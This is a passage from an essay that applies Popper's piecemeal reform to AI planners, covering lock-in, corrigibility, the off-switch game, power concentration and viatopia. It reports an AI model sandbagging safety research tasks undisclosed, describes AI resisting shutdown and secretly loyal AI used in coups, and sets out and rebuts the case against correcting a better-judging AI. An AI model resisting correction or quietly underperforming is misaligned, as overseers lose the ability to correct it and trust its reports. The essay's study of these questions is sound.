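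Counting joy as well as pain doesn't remove the problem. Knutsson (2019) argues that ordinary utilitarianism, which maximizes joy minus pain, has implications at least as bad. If a ruler could kill those million people and replace them with a million others who had 10 units of joy and no pain, the score would rise from nine million to ten million, so the killing would be right. The same reasoning would justify an AI in turning everyone into hedonium. Knutsson thinks killing to prevent suffering is less objectionable than killing to create more happiness. Many people will find both unacceptable, and may suspect that the mistake is trying to optimize any total.

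### From a rule for reformers to an objective for an optimizer

Reformers who follow Popper's rule try to remove some of the pain in the existing world. Moving from the first row of the table to the second improves both scores, so people who disagree about whether joy counts can work together on hospitals and unemployment insurance. The scores lead to very different results only when someone can choose the empty world. A health minister can't choose it, and wouldn't if she could, because like nearly everyone else she also cares about things that are not in her instructions.

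An optimizer given the same rule as its objective would compare every world it could bring about. If its only aim were to reduce suffering, it would give no weight to joy or to people's wish to stay alive. The more powerful it was, the more likely the empty world would be among its options.

The AI's designers could forbid it to kill, but it might then prevent all births, which would leave no one alive within about a century. If they forbade that too, it might keep everyone permanently unconscious. Even if they somehow ruled out every way of reducing suffering by getting rid of people or their minds, the task would still be enormous. *Karl Popper and Negative Utilitarianism* argues that only a global project of bioengineering could end suffering throughout the living world, and that this aim is in its own way as "totalitarian" as communism or fascism, though far more compassionate. Following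 Popper's modest rule this far would therefore require the kind of plan he meant it to prevent.

Popper told reformers to listen to people's complaints and look for remedies that don't create worse evils. An optimizer that counts only pain can't follow this advice, because it doesn't count a painless death as an evil.

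## Who could correct the planner

Popper had a further reason for telling reformers to listen to complaints, which applies even to rulers who have the right aim. Complaints tell them when a measure isn't working. In his 1940 lecture he imagined a benevolent dictator, who holds all the power and sincerely wants to use it well. His argument has five steps:

1. Rebuilding a whole society requires strong central rule by a few people.
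2. The work inconveniences many people for a long time, so they complain.
3. Some of their complaints are unreasonable, and the rulers must ignore or suppress these to get anything done.
4. In doing so, they also suppress reasonable complaints.
5. Without the reasonable complaints, the rulers can hardly tell whether their measures are doing the good they intended.

The dictator doesn't have to be cruel or stupid for this to happen. Popper gives little support for the fourth step, but it is plausible. People who have seen a neighbour punished for a foolish complaint will probably keep a sensible one to themselves. The rulers would also find it hard to tell sensible complaints from foolish ones, because they would already need to know whether the measure was working. Mao's government was in a similar position when officials sent it false harvest reports.

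Popper also warned that people who have made great sacrifices for a blueprint become dogmatically attached to it, and that powerful interests come to depend on its success. He saw another danger in the time such a plan takes, which is likely to be longer than one ruler's lifetime. If the next ruler prefers a different ideal, people may have suffered for nothing.

### Measuring welfare without complaints

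An AI planner could avoid some of this. It could track illness, income and sleep, and talk privately with millions of people every day, so it wouldn't have to wait for complaints. It could also consider every complaint on its merits, which a human dictator has neither the time nor the patience to do, so it would have less need to suppress the foolish ones. If the planner never punished anyone for complaining, it would probably learn more about people's troubles than any government has.

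Somebody has to choose what the planner measures. Suppose it tracks people's moods and moves the inhabitants of remote villages to comfortable flats in a city. Their moods improve. A few old people still object because nobody around them speaks their language any more, and they say their mood isn't what they care about. The planner's data show that these people are doing well, so their complaint looks unreasonable. More data about moods won't settle the dispute, which is about whether mood is the right thing to measure.

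In *Utopia and Violence*, Popper says that reasonable people apply two rules of legal procedure to opinions in general: hear both sides, and don't judge your own case. A planner that rules on objections to its own measure breaks the second rule, however carefully it considers them. Keeping the rule would require giving people outside the planner the authority to change the measure.

Popper is vague about how such criticism would reach the government. Shearmur (2023), in *Popper's Open Society and Its Problems*, complains that no existing institution does this well, and that citizens need help turning their concerns into criticisms that officials can answer. An AI assistant could help the old villagers explain what they had lost and find others in the same position, though it would still matter who had the power to act on what they said.

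### Persuasion instead of police

Popper's argument about complaints also supports his charge that propaganda is a form of violence, even if the planner never needs police. Suppose a planner closes a village school and a thousand parents object. It could reopen the school or talk to each parent until they no longer minded. If it measures success by the number of complaints, both methods work equally well, and talking may cost less than running the school. Parents who kept quiet out of fear could still raise their objections once the danger had passed, but those who had changed their minds would have none to raise, even if the school should have stayed open.

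Persuasion can also be harmless. The parents may be wrong, and the planner may only have explained that children learn more in the larger school. Their agreement is evidence that the closure was a good idea if the planner could persuade them only because it was right, but not if it could just as easily have convinced them of the opposite.

Courts deal with skilled advocates by letting the other side have one too. In *How to Make the Future Better* (Forethought, 2025), William MacAskill suggests something similar. He wants superintelligent advisers to be widely available, so that citizens can get the best possible advice on keeping power democratic. This would help only if the advisers were independent of the planner, and Acemoglu warned in Project Syndicate in 2023 that a large share of humanity might come to get its information from the same model. Skilled persuasion therefore escapes Popper's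 charge only if the planner faces opponents who could win the argument.

### A planner without successors

A computer program can run indefinitely with the same aim. This would solve Popper's problem of the successor who abandons the plan, but it would also remove one of the main ways dictators' mistakes have ended. The change of ruler was a relief for people who lived under Stalin's and Mao's plans. Stalin's successors released most of his political prisoners, and China's leaders broke up the communes within about seven years of Mao's death.

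Rulers sometimes correct themselves. Popper's example in *The Open Society And Its Enemies* is Lenin, who brought back money, markets and some private enterprise in 1921 after his first attempt to abolish them had wrecked the economy. But Lenin needed peasants to grow food and soldiers to obey him, while a planner with enough robots might need neither. MacAskill thinks even democratic countries could become autocratic once human labour has no economic or military value. Tanzanian farmers could frustrate their government by complying slowly, but this works only if the government wants their crops.

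An AI planner would probably still have successors of a kind, because it would help build newer versions of itself. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States might promise that its AI will never help trample on other countries. Each system would help build a new one only if the new one carried the same guarantee. The paper suggests that this would be hard, since engineers can't yet reliably steer a single system, let alone a long line of them. The planner's aim might therefore drift from version to version, but this wouldn't give people more control, because nobody would have chosen the new aim.

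### How AI could make a goal permanent

Lock-in is a state in which a goal or institution can no longer be changed from within or from outside. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that advanced AI would make it technically possible for an institution to pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) calls *AGI and Lock-in* the best extended discussion of the subject.

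The first part of their argument concerns storage. Human institutions change partly because people die and their replacements understand the founders' aims differently. Computers can keep several copies of a text and correct any copy that differs from the majority. Suppose an objective is a billion binary digits long, and each digit in each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in a given year. With three copies, corrected once a year, an error gets through when two copies fail at the same digit. The expected number of such errors per year is:

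10^9 × 3 × (10^-6)^2 = 0.003

This means about one error every three centuries. With seven copies, four have to fail together, which should happen less than once in twenty trillion years. The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently, so it doesn't cover a virus or a design fault that affects them all.

Even a perfectly preserved text can be ambiguous in new situations. The institution could keep copies of the original AI systems and restart them to ask how the goal applied. Other AI systems with the same goal would then act on the answer, and they would not age or lose interest.

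The conclusion holds only if engineers can give AI systems lasting goals, which they can't yet do reliably. The institution must also be strong enough to defeat any rebellion or rival, for example because most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. Finally, no stronger power can arrive from elsewhere. The argument doesn't establish how likely these conditions are. Before the paper appeared, Holden Karnofsky wrote in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in* that lock-in was a weak point in his own case for the importance of this century, and called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-in* fills in much of the technical detail, but nobody has experience with such institutions.

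AI could also make agreements permanent. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, two parties might make a binding commitment that lasted even if both came to regret it, and a world government with no rival states could keep the same constitution for an extremely long time.

MacAskill's remedy is to make new laws and institutions expire unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson held that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. The founders of Intelsat, the first global satellite communications network, began with interim agreements. After five years they started negotiating permanent ones, which took effect four years later. An expiry date gives later generations a regular chance to correct mistakes, but it protects them only if somebody can make an unwilling planner stop.

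### Popper's question about bad rulers

Popper asked how to organize political institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers can't do too much damage. Political philosophers since Plato have mostly asked who should rule, and have given answers such as the wisest (Plato) or the workers (Marx). Popper thought this was the wrong question, because any ruler may turn out badly.

Popper's practical answer is a constitution that lets a majority dismiss the government without bloodshed (*From the archives*, The Economist, 1988). He prefers democracy because he is certain that dictatorship is evil, and he doesn't claim that the majority will usually be right. Citizens can judge a government without understanding every policy, since living with the effects of its decisions gives them at least some qualification to do so.

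Much of the debate about superintelligence is over whose values the machine should have and who should build it. This is a new form of Plato's question of who should rule. Popper would ask what people could do if they got the answer wrong.

Popper's own solution is hard to apply to a planner far more intelligent than its subjects. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government assume rulers and subjects have roughly similar minds. A parliament can let a central bank set interest rates because it can follow what the bank does and take the power back. A superintelligent planner would understand the parliament far better than the parliament understood it. Rost lists six requirements for legitimate government and argues that a superintelligent authority would fail four of them. Better design might fix two of these failures, by limiting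 the planner's scope and making the arrangement more resilient, but citizens would still be unable to follow its reasons or contest its decisions effectively. The usual safeguards would also tend to fail together, because they all depend on people being able to see what the planner is doing.

People can notice harms they feel even when they don't understand the planner's reasoning. A patient who can't follow a surgeon's reasoning can still tell that the knee hurts more than before, and find another surgeon. Popper's method relies on this kind of knowledge. The method works much less well for a harm that takes thirty years to appear, or one that people would recognize only if they knew what the planner could have done instead.

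To dismiss a government, voters also need to know who is responsible and have an opposition that can take over. Popper preferred two-party systems partly for this reason. He thought that under a coalition, voters can't tell who is responsible, and a party that loses the election may stay in office. If a ministry, a company and an AI system ran the economy together, the ministry and the company could each blame the other or the AI. And if a country relied on a single AI for its food and electricity, its citizens might have a legal right to switch it off but couldn't do so safely without a working alternative.

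Popper wrote that no majority, "however large", ought to be able to abandon the rule of law that lets people remove a government. He would therefore deny that people may vote, even unanimously, to install a planner they could never remove. His position locks in one rule, which would limit what later generations could choose but keep them able to correct almost everything else.

### Corrigibility

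The nearest equivalent in AI research is corrigibility, an AI's acceptance of being corrected or shut down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) traces the idea to Nate Soares and colleagues, who in 2015 also wanted such an AI to repair broken safety measures and not to deceive its programmers. The philosopher Elliott Thornley defines corrigibility more narrowly. On his definition, the AI should shut down when somebody presses a shutdown button, and should neither prevent anyone from pressing it nor cause them to.

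Rost compares corrigibility to a constitutional limit on power, but corrigibility depends on the AI's own willingness to accept correction. A constitution can restrain even a president who wants to stay in office, as long as soldiers and judges refuse illegal orders. MacAskill distinguishes corrigibility from control, which means that the AI couldn't do serious harm even if it tried. Popper's answer is closer to control, because he wanted institutions that would work against bad rulers, and a corrigible planner would already be a good ruler in one respect.

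Some AI systems might accept correction because they are unsure what people want. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed this in 2017 with what they called the Off-Switch Game, which *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) discusses. Suppose an AI wants to do what is good for people, and has a plan that it thinks is worth +10 to them with probability q and −10 otherwise. Stopping is worth 0. The AI can go ahead, or let a person decide, who misjudges the plan with probability e. The expected values are:

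go ahead: 10q − 10(1 − q)

let the person decide: 10q(1 − e) − 10(1 − q)e

The AI does better to defer when the person is less likely to misjudge the plan than the AI is to be wrong about it (e < 1 − q). If the AI is 60 per cent sure of its plan, it does better to defer to anyone who errs less than 40 per cent of the time. If it is 99 per cent sure, the person must err less than 1 per cent of the time. A superintelligence would usually be much better informed than the people overseeing it, so this reason for accepting correction would weaken as the planner became more capable.

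The result changes if a bad plan would do much more harm than a good plan would do good. Suppose the AI is 99 per cent sure, but failure would do 500 units of harm instead of 10. Going ahead is then worth 9.9 − 5 = 4.9. If the person is wrong 30 per cent of the time, letting them decide is worth 6.9 − 1.5 = 5.4. Human oversight of large and irreversible measures can therefore be worth having, even when humans are much worse judges than the AI.

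This protection still depends on the AI accurately estimating how likely it is to be wrong. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) points out that a system sure of its understanding of the goal has no reason to change that understanding when a human objects. It may treat the objection as another obstacle to overcome, because engineers train AI agents to keep working through setbacks. Work by Garber and colleagues, cited in *The Oversight Game* (2025), shows that even an AI with the right goals may resist shutdown if it knows something the human doesn't.

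Researchers have therefore looked for kinds of corrigibility that don't depend on doubt. *Corrigibility Transformation* proposes modifying an AI's goal so that it scores an update as if the AI had been free to avoid it, and the AI loses nothing by accepting it. Another suggestion, which *The Veto Variable* (2026) attributes to the researcher Paul Christiano, is to reward deference during training until it becomes a stable habit. *The Veto Variable* still regards designing an agent that is reliably indifferent to correction as an unsolved problem. Correction also requires honest reports, and OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra model had done worse work on some safety research tasks without saying so.

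### The case against correcting a better judge

The opposing view is that a reliably good AI should not have to submit to worse human judgement. Popper quotes a passage from the *Statesman* in which Plato says much the same about human rulers, that those who act on knowledge and justice rule rightly "by law or without law, over willing or unwilling subjects". Plato had some reason to distrust the public. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he had seen Athenians vote for disastrous military campaigns and then for the execution of Socrates.

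A majority might likewise order an AI to persecute a minority, or to stop a vaccination campaign because of a rumour, and people would die because the AI had accepted correction. *The Veto Variable* cites a result by Smitha Milli and colleagues showing that when people aren't perfectly rational, an AI that acts on their underlying preferences can serve them better than one that follows their literal instructions. The philosopher Joseph Raz held that an authority is legitimate if obeying it helps people do what they already have reason to do. Rost notes that on this view people don't need to understand the authority's reasoning, only to assess its record.

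MacAskill gives another reason to want an AI with good values of its own. If its operators had bad aims, it might push back, as an honest adviser would. And if people lost control of the AI, its values would determine what happened to them. He acknowledges that aiming for good values may conflict with aiming for corrigibility. He also warns that an AI with a somewhat wrong moral view would probably want to preserve it, whereas one with a sound way of reflecting on ethics might correct itself.

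These arguments would be convincing if people knew that the AI was reliably good. But an AI that was sincerely mistaken about ethics would say the same things as one that was right, and might have just as good a record until it faced a new kind of decision. The power to correct the AI protects people in case it is mistaken. They could reasonably give up some of that power as their evidence improved, for example by letting an AI with a long record manage the electricity supply without asking permission for each step. They would have much less reason to give up the power to remove it from the job.

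An AI can also refuse to do something terrible without preventing people from switching it off. A soldier can likewise refuse to shoot prisoners and accept arrest, without trying to take command of the army. His refusal won't save the prisoners if someone else is willing to shoot them, so accepting shutdown can still mean letting something terrible happen. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* allows that different circumstances may call for different behaviour. An AI in the middle of surgery, for instance, should probably close the wound before it stops. But if the AI decides for itself which circumstances are exceptional, it can avoid correction whenever it is sure it is right.

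*Against Coercion* (2026) takes the AI's side in objecting to correction. It argues that advanced systems will pretend to hold any values that people impose by force, and that people should respect an AI's autonomy and expect the same in return. This resembles the give and take that Popper recommended. But he added that it takes two to make a discussion reasonable. People who had given up the means of correcting an AI could do little if it didn't return their respect.

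Some people would object even to a planner that was good and stayed good. The philosopher Philip Pettit thinks a person is unfree if someone else could interfere arbitrarily in their life, even if this never happens. Popper said that even a benevolent dictator robs everybody else of their responsibility. Someone whose child was starving might gladly accept that loss. The objection has more force once the planner has met people's urgent needs but they still have no say in how they live.

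### Who holds the switch

A corrigible AI has to accept correction from somebody. If that is one person, corrigibility would make them more powerful, and an AI that obeyed every order would serve a dictator better than any army. In his essay, MacAskill discusses the risk that officials or executives could stage a coup with AI systems secretly loyal to them. He also explains how a company or country could become something like a world government without planning to. Whoever built the first superintelligence would have to decide whose orders it followed, and the obvious choice would be the project's board. If the machine's labour soon made up nearly the whole economy, the board would decide what happened to everyone else.

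Economic centralization could also bring political centralization more gradually. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, whose model shows how AI might favour central ownership, describe three ways this could happen. Large firms can spend more on lobbying, and there is some evidence that American policy already follows the wishes of economic elites and organized interests more closely than those of average citizens. Firms whose AI systems search for and summarize the news can influence what people know. And if AI reduces the rewards for education, people may lose skills they need as citizens. The co-founder of Mrs. Fields, the biscuit chain with centrally run branches, said that a manager's responsibility was "to execute the plan – not to plan". People who spend their working lives carrying out other people's plans may get little practice in judging them.

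The evidence for these effects comes from earlier technologies, and the effect on education is especially uncertain. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think the political outcome will depend less on centralization itself than on whether people can hold the powerful to account. Acemoglu, who is more worried, argues that concentrated power would be dangerous even if AI could do all the calculations a market does, citing the Ukrainian famine, which did not come from a failure to calculate.

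Acemoglu concludes that people who share Hayek's wish for decentralization may now have to support regulation, which Hayek's admirers have usually opposed. Regulators can misuse their power too, so Popper's question applies to them. To spread power, MacAskill recommends that armed forces buy AI from more than one supplier, that several branches of government oversee it, and that even a company's senior executives have limited access to its systems. These measures work by ensuring that several people or institutions can refuse to cooperate. The measures would have to be in place before anyone gained control of all those people and institutions.

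## Whether small steps are enough in a fast transition

Legislators would need years to spread control over AI among several institutions, and they might not finish in time. Popper's method needs time because reformers have to change something, wait for the results and then correct their mistakes. It also relies on small changes adding up to large improvements. Critics argue that small improvements may instead lead a society into a dead end, and that AI may transform the world before anyone has completed a single round of trial and error.

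### Small improvements and local optima

J. McKenzie Alexander agrees with Popper that nobody knows enough to plan a whole society, but thinks Popper offered a false choice between fixing one thing at a time and rebuilding everything. When solving one problem would make others better or worse, he thinks reformers should study all the connected problems and change several things together, which he calls "multifaceted" social engineering. He compares this to a cook who looks at everything in a supermarket but buys only a few ingredients for a dish.

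His argument relies on a picture from biology. In 1932 Sewall Wright imagined the possible genetic make-ups of a species as a landscape, where the height of each point shows how well an organism with that make-up survives and reproduces. Natural selection pushes the species uphill, but it may get stuck on a low hill because every path to a higher one leads down first. The top of the low hill is a local optimum, which no small change can improve even though a better arrangement exists farther away.

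Alexander replaces the genes with policies and the organism's fitness with how well a society is doing. A reformer who accepts only immediate improvements will climb the nearest hill and stay there. Alexander also considers a more generous reading of Popper that lets reformers change several policies at once if the overall effect is good. They would then climb faster but still stop at the top of the same hill.

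A country can't safely switch from driving on the left to driving on the right by moving a tenth of its drivers at a time. Sweden switched everyone in a single morning in September 1967, twelve years after about 83 per cent of voters had rejected the idea in a referendum. Popper could still have approved of the change, because it concerned one institution and the Swedes could see how well driving on the right worked in Norway and Finland. The example therefore counts against taking small steps, but not against changing one institution at a time.

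Defenders of Popper can reply that a set of connected problems is just one larger problem, and that he set no upper limit on what piecemeal reform may take on. Alexander anticipates this reply and says that if they have to stretch the word "problem" that far, they have accepted his point. He cites the New Deal and Attlee's reforms as successes of multifaceted engineering, but Popper's defenders claim them too. Alexander departs from Popper more clearly when he says that reformers should sometimes accept things getting worse for a time. He thinks people agree to this more readily after a crisis, when they have less to lose.

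The landscape picture makes this advice look safer than it is, because anyone looking at the drawing can see the higher hill. Reformers are more like walkers in fog, who may suspect there is a higher hill somewhere but will end up lower if they set off downhill in the wrong direction. Alexander says leaving the upward path improves the chance of finding the highest point. This is true of computer programs that search for the best solution, because they can try thousands of routes and return to the best place they found. A society gets far fewer attempts and may be unable to go back.

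The measures in Alexander's own programme for defending the open society also depend on each other less than his theory suggests. He wants governments to open their borders slowly, make rich people disclose their wealth, and fine social media companies heavily enough to deter them. His model for the fines is Finland, where a businessman who had earned €6.5 million in a year paid €54,000 for speeding. These measures might reinforce one another, but a parliament could pass any of them separately and repeal it if it went badly.

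A superintelligence might overcome some of the uncertainty that planners face. Alexander doubts it would overcome much, and expects unpredictable events to limit even a well-informed AI to modest gains in economic resilience. If he is wrong, the local-optimum argument becomes stronger as the planner learns more, because a planner that can identify a better arrangement beyond the reach of small steps has a reason to pursue it. It is still unclear how sure the planner would need to be before attempting such a change.

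### How much depends on being able to go back

Suppose a country's present institutions produce 10 units of value a year. Its government is considering a new tax system and a new benefits system, each of which works badly without the other.

| Arrangement | Benefit per year |
|---|---|
| Present institutions | 10 |
| New taxes only | 8 |
| New benefits only | 7 |
| Both, if they work together | 15 |
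| Both, if they fail | 0 |

A reformer who tries one change at a time and keeps only improvements will reject both. The present arrangement is a local optimum. Let p be the chance that the joint reform works, and compare the options over ten years. The present institutions produce 100 in total. If failure is permanent, the joint reform is better when:

150p > 100, so p > 2/3

If the government can undo a failure after one year, it loses that year's benefits but gets 10 in each of the other nine. The joint reform is then better when:

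150p + 90(1 − p) > 100, so p > 1/6

The reform is the same size in both cases, but the ability to undo it makes a one-in-five chance worth taking. Much of the safety of Popper's method therefore comes from reversibility rather than smallness. Small changes are usually easier to undo, which is a good reason to prefer them, but a large change that people can reliably undo may be safer than a small one they can't.

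The required chance of success also depends on how long the government takes to notice a failure and repair it. If this takes k years, the required chance is k/(k + 5). It rises to one half when k is 5 and to two thirds when k is 10, because a reform that takes ten years to undo gives no benefit from being reversible within the ten years. A government that silences complaints makes k larger, so it should be more cautious about large reforms than a government that listens.

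Looking further ahead strengthens the case for reversible experiments but not for irreversible ones. Over fifty years, the joint reform needs only about a 4 per cent chance of success to be worth trying if the government can undo a failure after a year. If failure is permanent, it still needs a two-thirds chance. So someone who cares a great deal about the distant future has a strong reason to keep changes reversible.

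The calculation leaves out the harm to people in a bad year. If a benefit of 0 means famine, the government can restore the old farms a year later, but it can't bring back the people who starved. Popper would object to treating their deaths as an acceptable result of an experiment, however good the odds. Many reforms can be repealed without undoing all the harm they did.

### The first-try argument

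In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that people who build a superintelligence won't be able to undo their mistakes. He accepts that scientists could probably learn to make such a machine safe if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries, as they do in most fields. But he thinks a machine that is clever enough to be dangerous and has the wrong goals would kill everyone, so its builders have to succeed the first time they build one. They can practise on weaker systems, but he expects some of their methods to fail on a machine that can deceive or overpower them.

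If a design has ten separate parts that must all work the first time, and each has a 95 per cent chance of working, the whole design has about a 60 per cent chance (0.95^10 ≈ 0.6). In ordinary engineering, designers can learn from a failure and fix the part responsible, but in the case Yudkowsky describes, nobody would be left to fix it.

Yudkowsky agrees with Popper that people learn complicated things through their mistakes, but he argues that they can't learn from this particular one. A planner remaking the world with an untested superintelligence would face the same difficulty, so the argument doesn't favour Utopian engineering. Yudkowsky concludes that governments should agree not to let anyone build such a machine. Popper's manufacturer, who won't put a new engine into production from a blueprint alone, would have a similar reason not to build even the first engine if it might destroy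 the factory and everyone in it.

The disputed step is the claim that AI will divide sharply into systems that are safe to learn from and systems that are too dangerous to allow mistakes. If AI systems instead become more dangerous gradually, they may cause serious but limited accidents first, and people can learn from those. Whether they can learn fast enough depends partly on how fast AI improves. If a system's abilities grow tenfold before investigators have finished studying the last accident, their findings may no longer apply.

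### How fast AI is improving

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's progress by its time horizon, the length of task it completes in half of its attempts. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled human. METR's original chart showed time horizons doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer tasks and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially. If horizons keep doubling every four months, they will grow eightfold in a year and about four thousandfold over a four-year election cycle.

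The gains are clearest on tasks with answers that testers can check. Newsroom America reports that models did worse when METR tested their judgement. METR's staff did not find any of the model-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Governing a society is closer to this second kind of task, because there is no known correct answer to check a constitution against.

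The growth rate of METR's time horizons seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and allowed for uncertainty about how long humans need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, depending on which humans METR happened to test.

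Real work may also be much harder for AI than test tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared extrapolations from METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He used the length of task that models complete 80 per cent of the time, rather than METR's usual 50 per cent. The extrapolation gave 26.7 hours for September 2026, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply task lengths of about twelve minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Critics have replied that some of the real tasks may have been impossible, and that Anthropic, which has published less data, may be far ahead.

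AI is also speeding up its own development. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the increase to AI doing research. Mowshowitz says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human help, less than a year away. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't examine the case properly. The researchers who saw the redacted evidence were unsure how to interpret much of it.

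### The case for a gradual transition

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that fast progress in the laboratory doesn't mean fast change in society. They call AI "normal" because they think people should see it as a tool that spreads through society as other tools have, not as a separate and possibly superintelligent species. The word doesn't mean minor, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

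"AI as Normal Technology" divides the path from invention to everyday use into stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and people and organizations slowly learn to use the products. Each stage has its own speed limit. Factories took about forty years to benefit much from electric power, because owners had to redesign buildings and jobs around it. A hospital that wants an AI to prescribe drugs likewise has to test it, train its staff and settle who is liable for mistakes. If the AI prescribes badly in the first few hospitals, the others will find out before they buy it.

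If this is right, Popper's method can still work when invention is very rapid. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies he would have recognized, such as collecting evidence about actual harms and making institutions more resilient. They oppose keeping AI in a few trusted hands, partly because that would concentrate power.

Their later statements are more conditional. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) stressed that "normal" doesn't mean predictable, and argued that it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon takes over AI research and surpasses humans. In July 2026, Narayanan said in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework holds "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern. He takes that possibility seriously but doesn't think any laboratory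 achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work. He still defended the general view that October in *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), an episode of The Ezra Klein Show.

The stages describe hospitals and courts well, but they offer less protection inside AI companies, which can start using a new model on the day they finish training it. Narayanan acknowledges that software engineers and AI researchers have had to adapt before everyone else. A company could therefore go through several generations of AI while the rest of society was still adjusting to the first. Slow adoption also would not prevent a catastrophe that needs only one user, such as an attack with an engineered virus.

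Gradual change can also become irreversible. Suppose each of a hundred firms replaces its accountants with AI, and each could hire accountants again if the software failed. Once all of them have done it, young people stop training as accountants, and after twenty years there is nobody to hire. A piecemeal reformer who checks each step only by its immediate results could miss this, because each firm's decision was small and reversible when it was made.

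A fast transition doesn't make a utopian blueprint more attractive, because a planner in a hurry has less time to check the plan and is more likely to commit to a mistake before anyone notices it. People who fear a fast transition can instead try to slow the technology down or correct mistakes faster, for example by using AI to watch for early signs of harm. But they also need a way to decide which options are worth protecting while much else is changing.

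### Viatopia

MacAskill thinks neither Utopian nor piecemeal engineering can guide people through the arrival of superintelligence. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he proposes aiming instead for a viatopia (roughly, "by way of this place"). This is an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future without having chosen that future. He compares it to a teenager who doesn't know what career she wants but knows that a good education will help.

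MacAskill rejects utopianism for a reason close to Popper's. People in every generation have been confident that they knew what a perfect society would look like, and their descendants have found many of their utopias appalling. He sees no reason to think our own utopias would be any better.

He prefers piecemeal engineering, but thinks it can't tell us what to do when many huge problems arrive together. His example is whether to speed AI up, so that it cures diseases and makes everyone rich sooner, or slow it down, so that people have time to become wiser and better at cooperating. He worries that reformers who deal with one urgent problem at a time would take the quick gains and damage humanity's long-term prospects.

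This is a little unfair to Popper, who did tell reformers to deal with the greatest and most urgent evils first. Those evils include future disasters as well as present misery. About 60 million people die each year. Even if faster AI would prevent all of those deaths, a year's delay would be worth it if it lowered the risk of human extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points, counting only the eight billion people now alive. Nobody knows whether a delay would lower the risk that much. But a piecemeal reformer can compare the two dangers without picturing the best possible future, and someone aiming at viatopia would also need to estimate how much a delay would lower the risk.

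The two approaches lead to different judgments when nobody is suffering. Suppose a company sends out probes that claim every galaxy within reach, and will use them for a purpose its directors chose last year. Nobody alive is worse off, so a piecemeal reformer has no complaint to investigate. MacAskill can object that the company has taken away most of what later generations might have chosen. This is a good objection, but Popper's rule about present evils gives no obvious way to make it.

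### Goods for any society

To describe a viatopia, MacAskill adapts an idea from the political philosopher John Rawls. Rawls gave the name "primary goods" to things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health, freedom of thought and income. MacAskill suggests that there are also societal primary goods, which would benefit a society whatever future its members were aiming for. His provisional list includes:

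- material abundance;
- scientific knowledge and technological capability;
- the ability to avoid war and other destructive competition;
- the ability to gain from trade;
- very low levels of catastrophic risk.

He adds some conditions that would help a society work out its direction. People should keep many futures possible, and they should be able to reflect on their values and want to do so. Public debate should let better arguments win over time. Collective decisions should help people achieve what they value, and these arrangements should be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them.

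This aim is less demanding than a blueprint, and people with very different ideals could support much of it. But the goods aren't equally useful to everyone. The philosopher Thomas Nagel objected in 1973 that Rawls's primary goods suit some ways of life better than others. An Amish community could say the same about technological capability. It might prefer to do without, and its children may leave if the world around them greatly values such capability. The goods can also conflict, since some of the knowledge that produces abundance also helps people make weapons.

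Someone would have to decide how much to redistribute even if a government relied on competitive markets to provide these goods without choosing a destination. The government could break up monopolies, tax pollution, and accept whatever followed. Economists have proved that, under certain conditions, such markets reach a point where nobody can become better off without making somebody else worse off. But a world in which one person owns nearly everything can meet that description, and the theorem doesn't determine how much to redistribute.

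### Whether "near-best" brings back an ideal

To know whether a society is on track for a near-best future, we need some way to rank futures. Consider a utilitarian who wants the galaxies turned into hedonium (matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible) and someone who wants them full of varied civilizations. If a society is heading for hedonium, the utilitarian will think it is on track for a near-best future, while the other person will think it is heading for catastrophe. They could agree to divide the galaxies equally. But if each thinks that twice as many galaxies would be twice as good, each gets only half the value of their best possible future, and it is unclear whether half is enough to count as near-best.

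MacAskill answers that people in a viatopia don't have to know what is best. They set up good conditions for reflection, and later generations work it out. This improves on a fixed end-state because the goal stays open to revision. But it still assumes that there is a best outcome to find, or at least a compromise that everyone would consider close to the best. If Berlin was right that some values have no common measure, careful reflection might produce several admirable answers and no way to rank them.

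Removing the word "near-best" would take little away from the idea. People could aim for a society that has avoided disaster and can still reach many good futures. They can judge that without knowing which future is best, much as a doctor can keep a child healthy without knowing what job the child will have. This version is closer to Popper but less ambitious than MacAskill's, since a prosperous society that decides to stay on Earth would satisfy it.

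### The long reflection

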